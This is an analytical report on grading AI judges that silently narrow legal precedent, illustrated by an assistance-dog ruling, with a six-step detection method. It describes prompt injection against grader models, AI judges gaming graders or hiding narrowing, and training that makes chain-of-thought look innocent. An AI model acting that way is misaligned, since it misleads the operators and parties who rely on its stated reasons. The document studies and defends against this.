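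When Lee and colleagues trained a small model on the checklists, rewarding it for its total score, it got more final orders and issues right but raised fewer issues. They suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle points because a wrong conclusion on one issue tended to make the higher-level conclusions wrong too. An AI judge trained this way might say less about why a precedent applies.

Even a grader with an official answer key can miss a fatal error. Nagl describes a model that graded three judgments other models had written for Poland's public-procurement exam. The examiners had failed all three, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. The grading model gave them 85 to 90, even though it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis.

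*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) splits an answer into self-contained points and grades each one without needing a reference answer. Agreement between legal experts on correctness improved by 11% when they graded the separate points. The LLM judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.70 on a public set of questions but only 0.26 on a private one.

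Splitting an answer into separate points could hide narrowing completely, because the points don't show whether the leash was a condition. The lists used to measure rationale consistency have the same problem.

*A Two-Dimensional Evaluation Framework for Factual and Reasoning Assessment of LLMs* (Gultekin, Rossi Reich and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Bologna, uses Italian asylum cases to measure the truthfulness of an answer separately from the soundness of its reasoning, which a single score would mix together. A correct answer with a bad argument therefore scores high on truthfulness and low on reasoning. The narrowed dog reason would do well on both, as it would on DeCert's similar questions.

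### Conditions of a rule

Narrowing changes the conditions of a rule, and one study asked graders about conditions directly. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025), in *CourtReasoner*, had AI systems write the reasoning sections of US court opinions. Lawyers and paralegals then examined 292 of these outputs, based on 50 cases. For each authority that a system cited, they asked three questions in order:

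1. Is the authority relevant?
2. Does the output correctly identify the conditions of the rule it cites?
3. Does the output show that the facts meet those conditions?

More than 60% of the outputs from leading models contained invalid arguments, and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. Two annotators agreed on the conditions 73% to 92% of the time, depending on the system and the version of the case. They agreed less often on whether arguments were valid. Han and colleagues think conditions are easier to grade because the text usually states them explicitly. The agreement on conditions is encouraging for human graders, although the agreement rates are not corrected for chance.

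Model graders did poorly on the same question. Five models scored the conditions in the 50 outputs that GPT-4o Deep Research wrote from unaltered cases, and their scores correlated with the annotators' at between 0 and 0.23. For other systems and altered cases, the correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.85, but many of them were calculated from ten outputs. All five graders are from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. The published scores also do not distinguish conditions the system left out from conditions it added.

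*CourtReasoner* concerns rules that appear inside a longer argument. Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026), in *LP-Eval*, come closer to the skill needed here, because they graded short statements of what the law is according to a past case. Two models each wrote a statement for 50 paragraphs from ten decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A final-year law student and a researcher with a doctorate in law scored the 100 statements from 1 to 3 on several qualities. Three of these bear on narrowing:

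- **Fidelity:** whether the paragraph and its context support the statement.
- **Fact independence:** whether the statement avoids the particular facts of the case.
- **Generality:** whether the statement is general enough to serve as a legal norm.

"An airline must carry an assistance animal on a leash" might lose marks for the last two. A careless grader could still give it full marks for fidelity, because the judgment mentions a leash.

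Xu and colleagues found high agreement between graders, but they measured it with Gwet's AC1, which can be high just because most marks are the same. The two experts agreed with each other at about 0.95, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS agreed with them at 0.91 and 0.93. Average scores for fidelity and fact independence were 2.95 and 2.96 out of 3, so about 95% of those marks must have been 3s. Two smaller models gave every statement top marks for everything, so on these two qualities they would have matched the experts nearly every time without telling good statements from bad ones.

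The experts rated statements from well-established cases higher overall than those from recent cases (2.66 against 2.35), but GPT-OSS's scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. GPT-OSS had also written half of the statements, which may have made it a generous grader. Xu and colleagues did not include any deliberately narrowed statements, so their results can't show whether a grader would catch one.

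Nagl reports a weaker result for Swiss headnotes, which are short official summaries of what a decision establishes. A model grader's scores correlated with expert ratings at 0.26, the same correlation as a simple measure of word overlap between the graded headnote and the official one.

People find this difficult too, because judges rarely state how general their rulings are. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a language model to extract legal questions from Italian tax judgments and asked two experts with doctorates in tax law to score the results. The experts gave identical scores least often on how generally the question was stated, at 64.3% of the time. One extracted question was whether a new farming business that is not yet producing anything can deduct the VAT on a tractor. The ruling could be about tractors, farm equipment or anything a new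 business buys to get started. An operator can avoid some of this disagreement by fixing the recorded reason in advance, but the grader still has to decide how general the AI judge's version is.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Some researchers think checklists miss what experienced lawyers recognise as good work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising attorneys and 30 tasks typical of large US law firms. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision, completeness and nuance. For some tasks, the attorneys scored answers against a checklist that other legal experts had written. For the rest, they saw two answers at a time and picked the better one.

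The attorneys' choices closely matched the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for their checklist scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring. About three quarters of comparisons on individual checklist items were ties, so the items usually did not separate a better answer from a worse one.

The figure of 0.908 reflects many choices combined, an average of 17 for each pair of quality levels on each task. A single choice favoured the intended answer only 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the checklist scores. If each choice were right 66.9% of the time and independent of the others, the majority of 17 would be right more than nine times in ten. An operator with one grader would get accuracy closer to 66.9%.

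Much of the advantage was also associated with length. Choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the attorneys judged 300 of these altered pairs. Their preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Longer legal answers may contain more useful analysis, so this doesn't prove that the attorneys were responding only to length.

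Asking which answer is better is probably a poor way to find narrowing. "The dog was an assistance animal on a leash" is longer than the recorded reason and more precise about the facts, so a lawyer who sees both without knowing which ground the court relied on could reasonably prefer it.

Using several model graders may not correct mistakes they share. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four models graded answers to Brazilian exams for future judges and ranked the competing systems almost identically (0.984, where 1 is complete agreement). Nagl points out that the study compared the graders only with one another, not with people. In a study of Thai bar-exam essays that Nagl also reviews, three examiners disagreed about some questions that the official grading rules left open. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority's reading, and none reproduced the defensible minority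 reading.

Graders can also be manipulated. Another study in Nagl's review placed instructions to the grader inside the answers, and these attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against graders that used checklists. An AI judge that learned to write for its grader could exploit this without changing how it decides cases.

### Which facts the reason makes necessary

To recognise narrowing, a grader has to see that the leash could matter in a later case. The factor lists in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* test part of this skill. Models compared 253 pairs of cases in each of three tasks, with four factors per case.

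| Task | Accuracy of the five reasoning models |
|---|---|
| List every difference that could weaken the precedent | 100% |
| Say whether one side can emphasise a given difference and whether the other can play it down | 65% to 92% |
| List every difference that matters | 11% to 34% |

In the dog example, the passenger might play down the missing leash by noting that the new dog wore a muzzle, which also makes it safer. The third task requires this kind of analysis for every difference at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model's list was exactly right. GPT-5 did best on the second task, and a Qwen model did best on the third. Both now have successors, so the low scores don't establish a limit on current models.

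The first task matters most for narrowing because it includes finding facts that helped the earlier winner and are missing from the new case. The leash is such a fact, and the models found every fact of this kind. But the cases listed only factors and outcomes, not the court's reasons, so a missing leash counted as a difference whether or not the earlier court had relied on it, much as it would under the result model. An AI model could therefore score 100% without distinguishing facts the earlier ruling depended on from facts that were merely present.

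The next table applies the graders' different questions to the dog ruling. The answers are predictions based on how each study defined its question.

| What the grader asks | Recorded reason | Reason narrowed to leashed animals |
|---|---|---|
| Does it raise the dog's status and decide it as the court did? | Full marks | Full marks |
| Is each separate point correct? | One correct point | Two correct points |
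| Is it true and soundly argued? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it general and free of the case's particular facts? | Top marks | Should lose marks |
| Does it state the conditions of the ruling correctly? | Yes | No, if the grader reads the leash as a condition |
| Is it the better of the two? | Possibly | Possibly, because it is more detailed |

The first three questions can't distinguish the two reasons. Neither can Engel and colleagues' eight criteria or the rationale-consistency score, because a narrowed reason can be polished, accurate and complete. The fourth and fifth questions come closer, but a grader could still treat "on a leash" as harmless description. The grader needs to ask more specifically which facts the reason makes necessary.

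None of these studies reports how accurately people or models answer that question. Nagl proposes testing graders with altered versions of the same answer. One version omits a decisive reason and should therefore lose credit. Others add padding, paraphrase the answer or cite invented authorities, but none adds a condition the court did not impose.

Specific questions may work better than general ones. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS for an overall score without the intermediate questions, its agreement with the experts fell to 0.85. Lee and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more when they graded separate issues than when they marked the whole answer out of ten, even though the second method gave them the full judgment. But greater agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, especially if every model reads "on a leash" in the same lenient way.

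A future study would also need to report separately how many narrowed reasons each grader caught and how many faithful ones it wrongly flagged, because overall agreement can rank a grader that never detects narrowing above one that usually does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI judge narrows precedent in 10 of 200 rulings. One grader catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 19 of the 190 faithful reasons, so it is right about 180 of the 200, or 90%. Another calls all 200 faithful and is right about 190, or 95%.

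## An evaluation that would detect and penalize narrowing

To catch a narrowed ruling, an operator has to identify which facts the AI judge now treats as necessary and compare them with the facts the original court needed. The operator also has to check that the judge decides new cases the way its reasons suggest. The six steps proposed below combine these checks. They draw on the evidence already described, but their scores, error rates and working hours are illustrative.

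1. Record which facts each reference ruling's reason needs and which it does not.
2. Have the AI judge state its reason as a list of necessary conditions.
3. Classify that reason as the same as the recorded one, narrower, broader or different.
4. Have people decide whether the recorded reason was ambiguous on the point that changed.
5. Give the judge fresh targeted test cases.
6. Check whether its later rulings rely on the added condition.

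Published proposals cover parts of such an evaluation. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies the habits of wargame referees to models that grade other models. It recommends logging a rationale for every verdict and having people check a sample, but it did not test that advice. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) audits AI systems that screen job applicants and checks whether their stated assessments agree with the applicant's résumé. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) concludes that current US federal law does not let courts enforce arbitration awards made without human involvement, and suggests reforms including explainability and meaningful judicial review. An explanation can help a party contest its own award, but detecting narrowing also requires comparing the explanation with an earlier ruling.

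### Recording what the old reason needs

A lawyer labels every fact that helped the winner in each ruling as necessary to the court's reasoning, unnecessary, or unclear, and quotes the passage that supports each label. In the dog ruling, the dog's status as an assistance animal is necessary and the leash is unnecessary. The lawyer also notes whether an assistance animal needs a certificate, and which missing facts count in the airline's favour. Without those notes, nobody could prove that the judge had narrowed the ruling.

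This takes legal judgment. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that courts do not label the binding part of a judgment, and that this part is an abstract legal concept rather than a particular piece of text. The lawyer also needs a definition of what binds. Suppose the court, in deciding the case about a leashed dog, added that it would have said the same about a loose one. Under the definition that Tyler finds in most American courts, that sentence might not bind anyone, because the court did not need it to decide the case. An operator who wants the sentence to bind the AI judge has to say so in advance.

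A second lawyer should check which facts the first marked as necessary. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), one expert picked out the rationales in ten human-rights cases and another assessed whether they were enough to decide the outcome. Checking whether the marked facts are enough can show that one is missing, but not that one is unnecessary. If the first lawyer had wrongly marked the leash as necessary, the two marked facts would still be enough for the passenger to win. The operator should therefore also ask the second lawyer, for each marked fact, whether the court's reason would still apply without it.

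### Getting the judge to state its conditions

The AI judge then decides the old case again. It needs to see the recorded reason, since the operator can't fairly penalize it for departing from a reason it never saw. Because that reason reveals who won, the operator should run a separate verdict test with the ruling hidden. In both tests, the operator should hide the marks on the individual facts from the judge.

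Besides writing its ordinary rationale, the judge fills in a short form. For each fact, it indicates whether the ruling would still bind a later judge if that fact were missing. It can enter alternatives, such as "a leash or a muzzle". At the end, it indicates whether its answers differ from the recorded reason and, if so, why. A judge that writes "an assistance animal on a leash" must then indicate whether the leash is a condition or only a description.

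*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* describes similar rules for drafting decisions in Polish procurement disputes. The draft could use only provisions and facts extracted in an earlier step, and it had to explain why the facts did or did not meet each condition. This reduced the risk of invented reasoning.

The operator should publish the form with the ruling. If the judge ticks "not needed" beside the leash, the next passenger can quote that answer.

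### Classifying the difference

Software can list every combination of the recorded facts and work out which combinations each reason covers. Comparing the two sets gives the classification.

| Class | Cases that the judge's reason covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Exactly the cases that the recorded reason covers | Assistance animal |
| Narrower | Only some of them | Assistance animal on a leash |
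| Broader | All of them and some others | Assistance animal or family pet |
| Different | Some others, but not all of them | Any animal on a leash |

The same comparison works for facts that come in degrees. In the tax example, a rule that requires 20 months abroad covers fewer cases than one that requires 12, so it is narrower.

The software can only compare what the judge put on the form, so a grader still has to read the rationale. *GRACE* (2026) used a model to grade AI-written answers about Canadian statutes, and two of its rules are worth copying. The grader had to work through the statute before reading an answer's conclusion, and name a specific defect whenever it gave less than full marks. Here, the grader would list the conditions it finds in the rationale before looking at the form. To call a reason narrower, it would have to name the added fact and describe a possible case that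 loses protection.

A measure from Raina and colleagues could help decide which rationales to read first. They compared the factual paragraphs a model cited with those the court cited, using an F1 score, which falls for both missing and extra paragraphs. Suppose the original court cited only the paragraph about the dog's status, and the AI judge cites that one and the paragraph about the leash. The judge has cited everything the court did, but only half of its citations match, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. Rationale consistency would still be 1. But F1 would fall equally if the judge mentioned the leash only as harmless background, so it can't replace reading the rationales.

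### Ambiguity, fresh cases and later rulings

When a reason looks narrower, two or three lawyers read the original judgment and decide whether it requires a leash, rules that requirement out or leaves the point open. They don't see the AI judge's rationale or know which side the change would help. If they disagree, the operator should treat the reason as ambiguous, because careful lawyers can read it differently. The AI judge then loses no marks for a reasonable reading, and the operator clarifies the record. People need to do this step because model graders tend to treat similar legal ideas as the same one.

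In the fifth step, the operator runs the targeted cases for each ruling, along with a reworded version of the original. The targeted cases remove the ruling's unneeded facts all at once and then one at a time. The operator should first try these cases on judges whose rules it knows, for example by instructing one copy of the model to require a leash and another to ignore leashes. If both copies find for the passenger with the unleashed dog, the case can't detect narrowing and needs rewriting. *Thumb on the scale* similarly recommends showing, before any run, that the AI could have taken the other path.

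In the last step, the operator collects the later rulings in real disputes that cite the dog ruling, or should have cited it, and checks whether any would have come out differently under the recorded reason. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that a model could check whether a human judge's new decision is consistent with the trend of past cases. The trend of an AI judge's own rulings would be a poor standard, because a judge that had already added the leash to thirty rulings would be consistent when it did so again.

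The operator shouldn't delay this check for long. Mullins argues that how related cases treat a ruling influences how later courts can interpret it. If ten rulings in a row mention a leash, even a well-meaning judge may conclude that the leash matters.

### Three judges and one dog

Suppose three AI judges take the evaluation. One follows the dog ruling, one narrows it silently, and one narrows it and says so. The record is the same for all three, and in it the dog's status is necessary and the leash is not.

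| Step | Faithful judge | Silent judge | Open judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the old facts | Passenger | Passenger | Passenger |
| 1. Recorded reason | Assistance animal | Assistance animal | Assistance animal |
| 2. Conditions the judge states | Assistance animal | Assistance animal, leash | Assistance animal, leash, with a note that the record requires only the first |
| 3. Classification | Same | Narrower | Narrower |
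| 4. Was the record ambiguous? | The question doesn't arise | No | No |
| 5. Assistance dog off the leash | Passenger | Airline | Airline, with another note to the operator |
| 6. Later rulings | None depends on a leash | Two passengers lost because they had no leash | None depends on a leash, because the operator rejected the change |
| Outcome-only score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reason score | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

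The open judge gets half a mark because its report let the operator stop the change before a real passenger lost. It doesn't get a full mark, since it had no power to change the ruling.

Judges must get some credit for reporting that they narrowed a precedent, or training would teach them to stay silent. A judge that narrows silently gets a reason score of 1 if it escapes detection and 0 if it is caught. If the evaluation catches silent narrowing with probability d, silence scores 1 − d on average, while reporting scores 0.5. Reporting therefore scores higher only if the evaluation catches more than half of silent narrowing. With a weaker grader, the operator would have to give more credit for reports.

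A more careful silent judge might enter only "assistance animal" on its form and still rule against the passenger with the unleashed dog. The first four steps would not detect this. The fifth would, unless the judge recognised the test case. Only the sixth step could then catch it, and by that time a real passenger would have lost, although she could quote the form.

### How many alarms would be false

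Suppose again that an AI judge has narrowed 10 of 200 rulings. A grader that catches 80% of the narrowed reasons and wrongly flags 10% of the 190 faithful ones makes 8 correct flags and 19 false ones, so about 70% of its flags are false.

The operator could require two graders to flag a ruling before acting on it. If the graders have the same error rates and err independently, both will flag about 6 of the 10 narrowed rulings (0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4) and about 2 of the 190 faithful ones (0.1 × 0.1 × 190 = 1.9). That is a much better list to give a lawyer, though it misses one or two more narrowed rulings than a single grader would.

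However, two models may not err independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their mistakes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no link and 1 means identical mistakes, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Across all pairs of leading models from different companies, the average correlation was 0.42. Models from different companies can share training data, training methods and blind spots, although the experiment did not identify what caused the correlation.

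If two graders each flag a ruling with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both flag it is p² + ρp(1 − p). The table applies this formula to the 200 rulings and assumes that the published correlations also apply to legal reasons and hold within each group of rulings.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Narrowed rulings flagged, of 10 | Faithful rulings flagged, of 190 |
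|---|---|---|
| One grader | 8.0 | 19.0 |
| Two agree, independent errors | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Two agree, correlation 0.07 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Two agree, correlation 0.42 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| Two agree, correlation 0.56 | 7.3 | 11.5 |

With the higher correlations, most of the alarms are false again. The 0.07 is the average Hossain and colleagues found when they paired a leading model with a small open one. But the small open models were right only about two thirds of the time in their test, so the pairing would probably not have the error rates assumed here.

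Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is fairly close to asking whether a judgment requires a leash. Together, their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models with the same average accuracy would have been right 99.99%. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better.

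The grader may also share errors with the AI judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders accept wrong answers when they would have made the same mistake, and that some graders greatly overrate models from the same provider. If the AI judge treats "on a leash" as a harmless addition, a grader built on the same model may well accept it too.

A lawyer or a targeted case is therefore a better second check than another model. Lawyers could read all 27 rulings the single grader flagged and discard most of the false alarms. They should also read some of the other 173, which include the two narrowed rulings the grader missed. A random sample of 50 has about an even chance of containing at least one of them.

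### Choosing a penalty

The operator can combine the verdict and the reason into one score in several ways. The simplest is to multiply them, as Wang and colleagues did in training reward models. Sun and colleagues put the verdict first and let reasons break ties. With v for the verdict score, r for the reason score and λ for a weight between 0 and 1, their formula is:

score = (v + λr) ÷ (1 + λ)

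Because λ is less than 1, a right verdict with the worst possible reason still scores higher than a wrong verdict with a perfect one. The table uses λ = 0.5. The operator can also leave the training reward unchanged and send suspected cases of narrowing to a person.

| Rule | Faithful judge | Silent judge | Open judge | Wrong verdict, right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict × reason | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
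| Verdict first | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Referral without a penalty | 1, no referral | 1, with referral | 1, with referral | 0 |

Multiplying the verdict score by the reason score suits testing. An operator deciding whether to release a new version wants to know how many rulings it reproduces for the recorded reasons, so good verdicts shouldn't make up for bad reasons. Lawyers can remove false alarms before anyone relies on the score. The operator should still report the two scores separately, because a product of zero could come from either.

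In training, there may be no time to correct false flags. If an operator multiplied the scores using the single grader's flags, 19 of its 27 penalties would fall on faithful reasons, and each would reduce the reward for a correct ruling to zero. The judge might learn to avoid whatever triggers a flag, for example by leaving harmless facts out of its rationales. Putting the verdict first limits the harm, since a false flag then lowers the score only from 1 to 0.67.

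Sun and colleagues use verdict-first scoring only to rank several attempts at the same case, so it is less lenient towards the silent judge than it looks. If one attempt gives the recorded reason and another adds the leash condition, training favours the first whatever the value of λ. Wang and colleagues' results show that multiplication can also work in training, but their scorer compared plain lists of reasons and didn't have to find a hidden condition.

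Referral is the safest choice while the grader's error rates are unknown, and it also suits ambiguous rulings. But a judge that narrows precedent silently loses no reward under referral, so training does not tend to correct this behavior.

### Published reasons and private reasoning

The evaluation should penalize the judge only for what it publishes. *Follow the Norm* (2026) argues that accountability depends on the explanation an actor offers, not on internal processes that nobody can observe. On this view, even an explanation that a model makes up afterwards gives an auditor something to examine. Linna and Linna likewise require that parties, appeal courts and the public be able to scrutinize every step of a legal decision, which is possible only if the reasons are published.

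The operator should read the judge's private reasoning for warnings but not score it. When Google accidentally penalized such text, mentions of shortcuts fell but the shortcuts themselves did not. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training on published output alone can also teach a model to make its private reasoning look safe, so even unscored reasoning may not stay informative. The operator should therefore investigate suspicious reasoning, but not treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that the judge isn't narrowing precedent.

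### Objections to grading the reasons

An evaluation that rewards a judge for following recorded reasons also rewards it for following bad ones. Suppose the dog ruling was too broad, and loose assistance dogs have since bitten several passengers. A judge that keeps applying the ruling still scores 1. The operator's best protection is to let a judge follow a ruling and report a doubt about it without losing marks. If the operator then amends the record, the judge earns full marks for following the new reason. This works only if someone reads the reports and responds to them.

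Critics could also say that the evaluation just moves the argument from the judge to whoever records the reasons, and they would be largely right. Scholars disagree even about whether a court's stated holding is what binds. Capps contrasts Larry Alexander, who defends that traditional view, with Randy Kozel, who thinks it neither describes nor justifies what courts do. *Thumb on the scale* similarly criticizes AI evaluations because the grader and the author of the marking scheme decide what the test measures, but nobody reports their influence on the results.

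Moving the argument still helps, because the lawyers record the reason before the next dispute arises, and nobody yet knows which party it will benefit. The operator can publish the record with the supporting quotations, report how often its two lawyers disagreed, and let parties challenge an entry. The operator should not have several models write the record and treat their agreement as proof, since they may all misread the judgment in the same way.

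The evaluation is labor-intensive. If two lawyers each spend 45 minutes on every ruling, 200 rulings take 300 hours. Checking 1,000 targeted cases at five minutes each adds about 83 hours. Each new version of the judge adds about 51 hours if two lawyers each spend 20 minutes on each of the 27 flagged rulings and a sample of 50 others. The first round includes all three tasks and takes nearly eleven 40-hour weeks of one person's time. Later rounds repeat only the last task and take a little over one week.

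Training the lawyers would add to the cost. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* found little existing guidance on evaluating legal rationales, so four experts labelled three pilot decisions, met to settle their disagreements and revised their instructions. An operator can save money by starting with the rulings that later parties rely on most. *GRACE* also audited only a sample, and kept the unaudited answers because a lack of auditing doesn't make an answer defective. That is reasonable for a dataset, but an unaudited ruling may continue to determine the outcome of real disputes.

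Finally, judges can game this evaluation too. The easiest way may be to distinguish new cases instead of narrowing old rulings. A judge biased toward the airline can accept that the dog ruling never depended on a leash, then point out that the new flight was full or that the new dog was unusually large. Distinguishing is legitimate, so the classification would not flag it. To catch this, the operator has to track how often the judge distinguishes each ruling, which side benefits, and whether the new facts were on the list of factors recorded in advance. A judge that distinguishes the dog ruling in nine cases out of ten has left it with little effect, although each decision might look reasonable alone.

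### The case for checking only verdicts

A program can run an outcome-only check on every new version of the judge with almost no compute, and the result is hard to dispute because the check only compares the judge's answer, such as "passenger", with the expected one. It needs no grader, so it avoids the false alarms just calculated, and the judge can't improve its score with persuasive prose. It also measures who wins, which the parties usually care about more than the scope of the rule.

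For some decisions, that is enough. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light. A short description justifies the ticket, and demanding a full explanation would be unreasonable. Some decisions also have stakes too low to justify giving full reasons. If an operator's rulings bind only the parties, as is usual in arbitration, later parties lose nothing from narrowing, and the six steps would mostly be wasted effort.

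The argument is weaker where later parties are meant to rely on the rulings, because a score that nobody can dispute is of little use to the passenger with the unleashed dog if it doesn't measure what protects her. Targeted cases keep most of the advantages of an outcome-only check, because software scores them by comparing verdicts. An operator that can't afford all six steps should keep its outcome-only check, have lawyers record the reasons for its most important rulings, and add targeted cases for those rulings.
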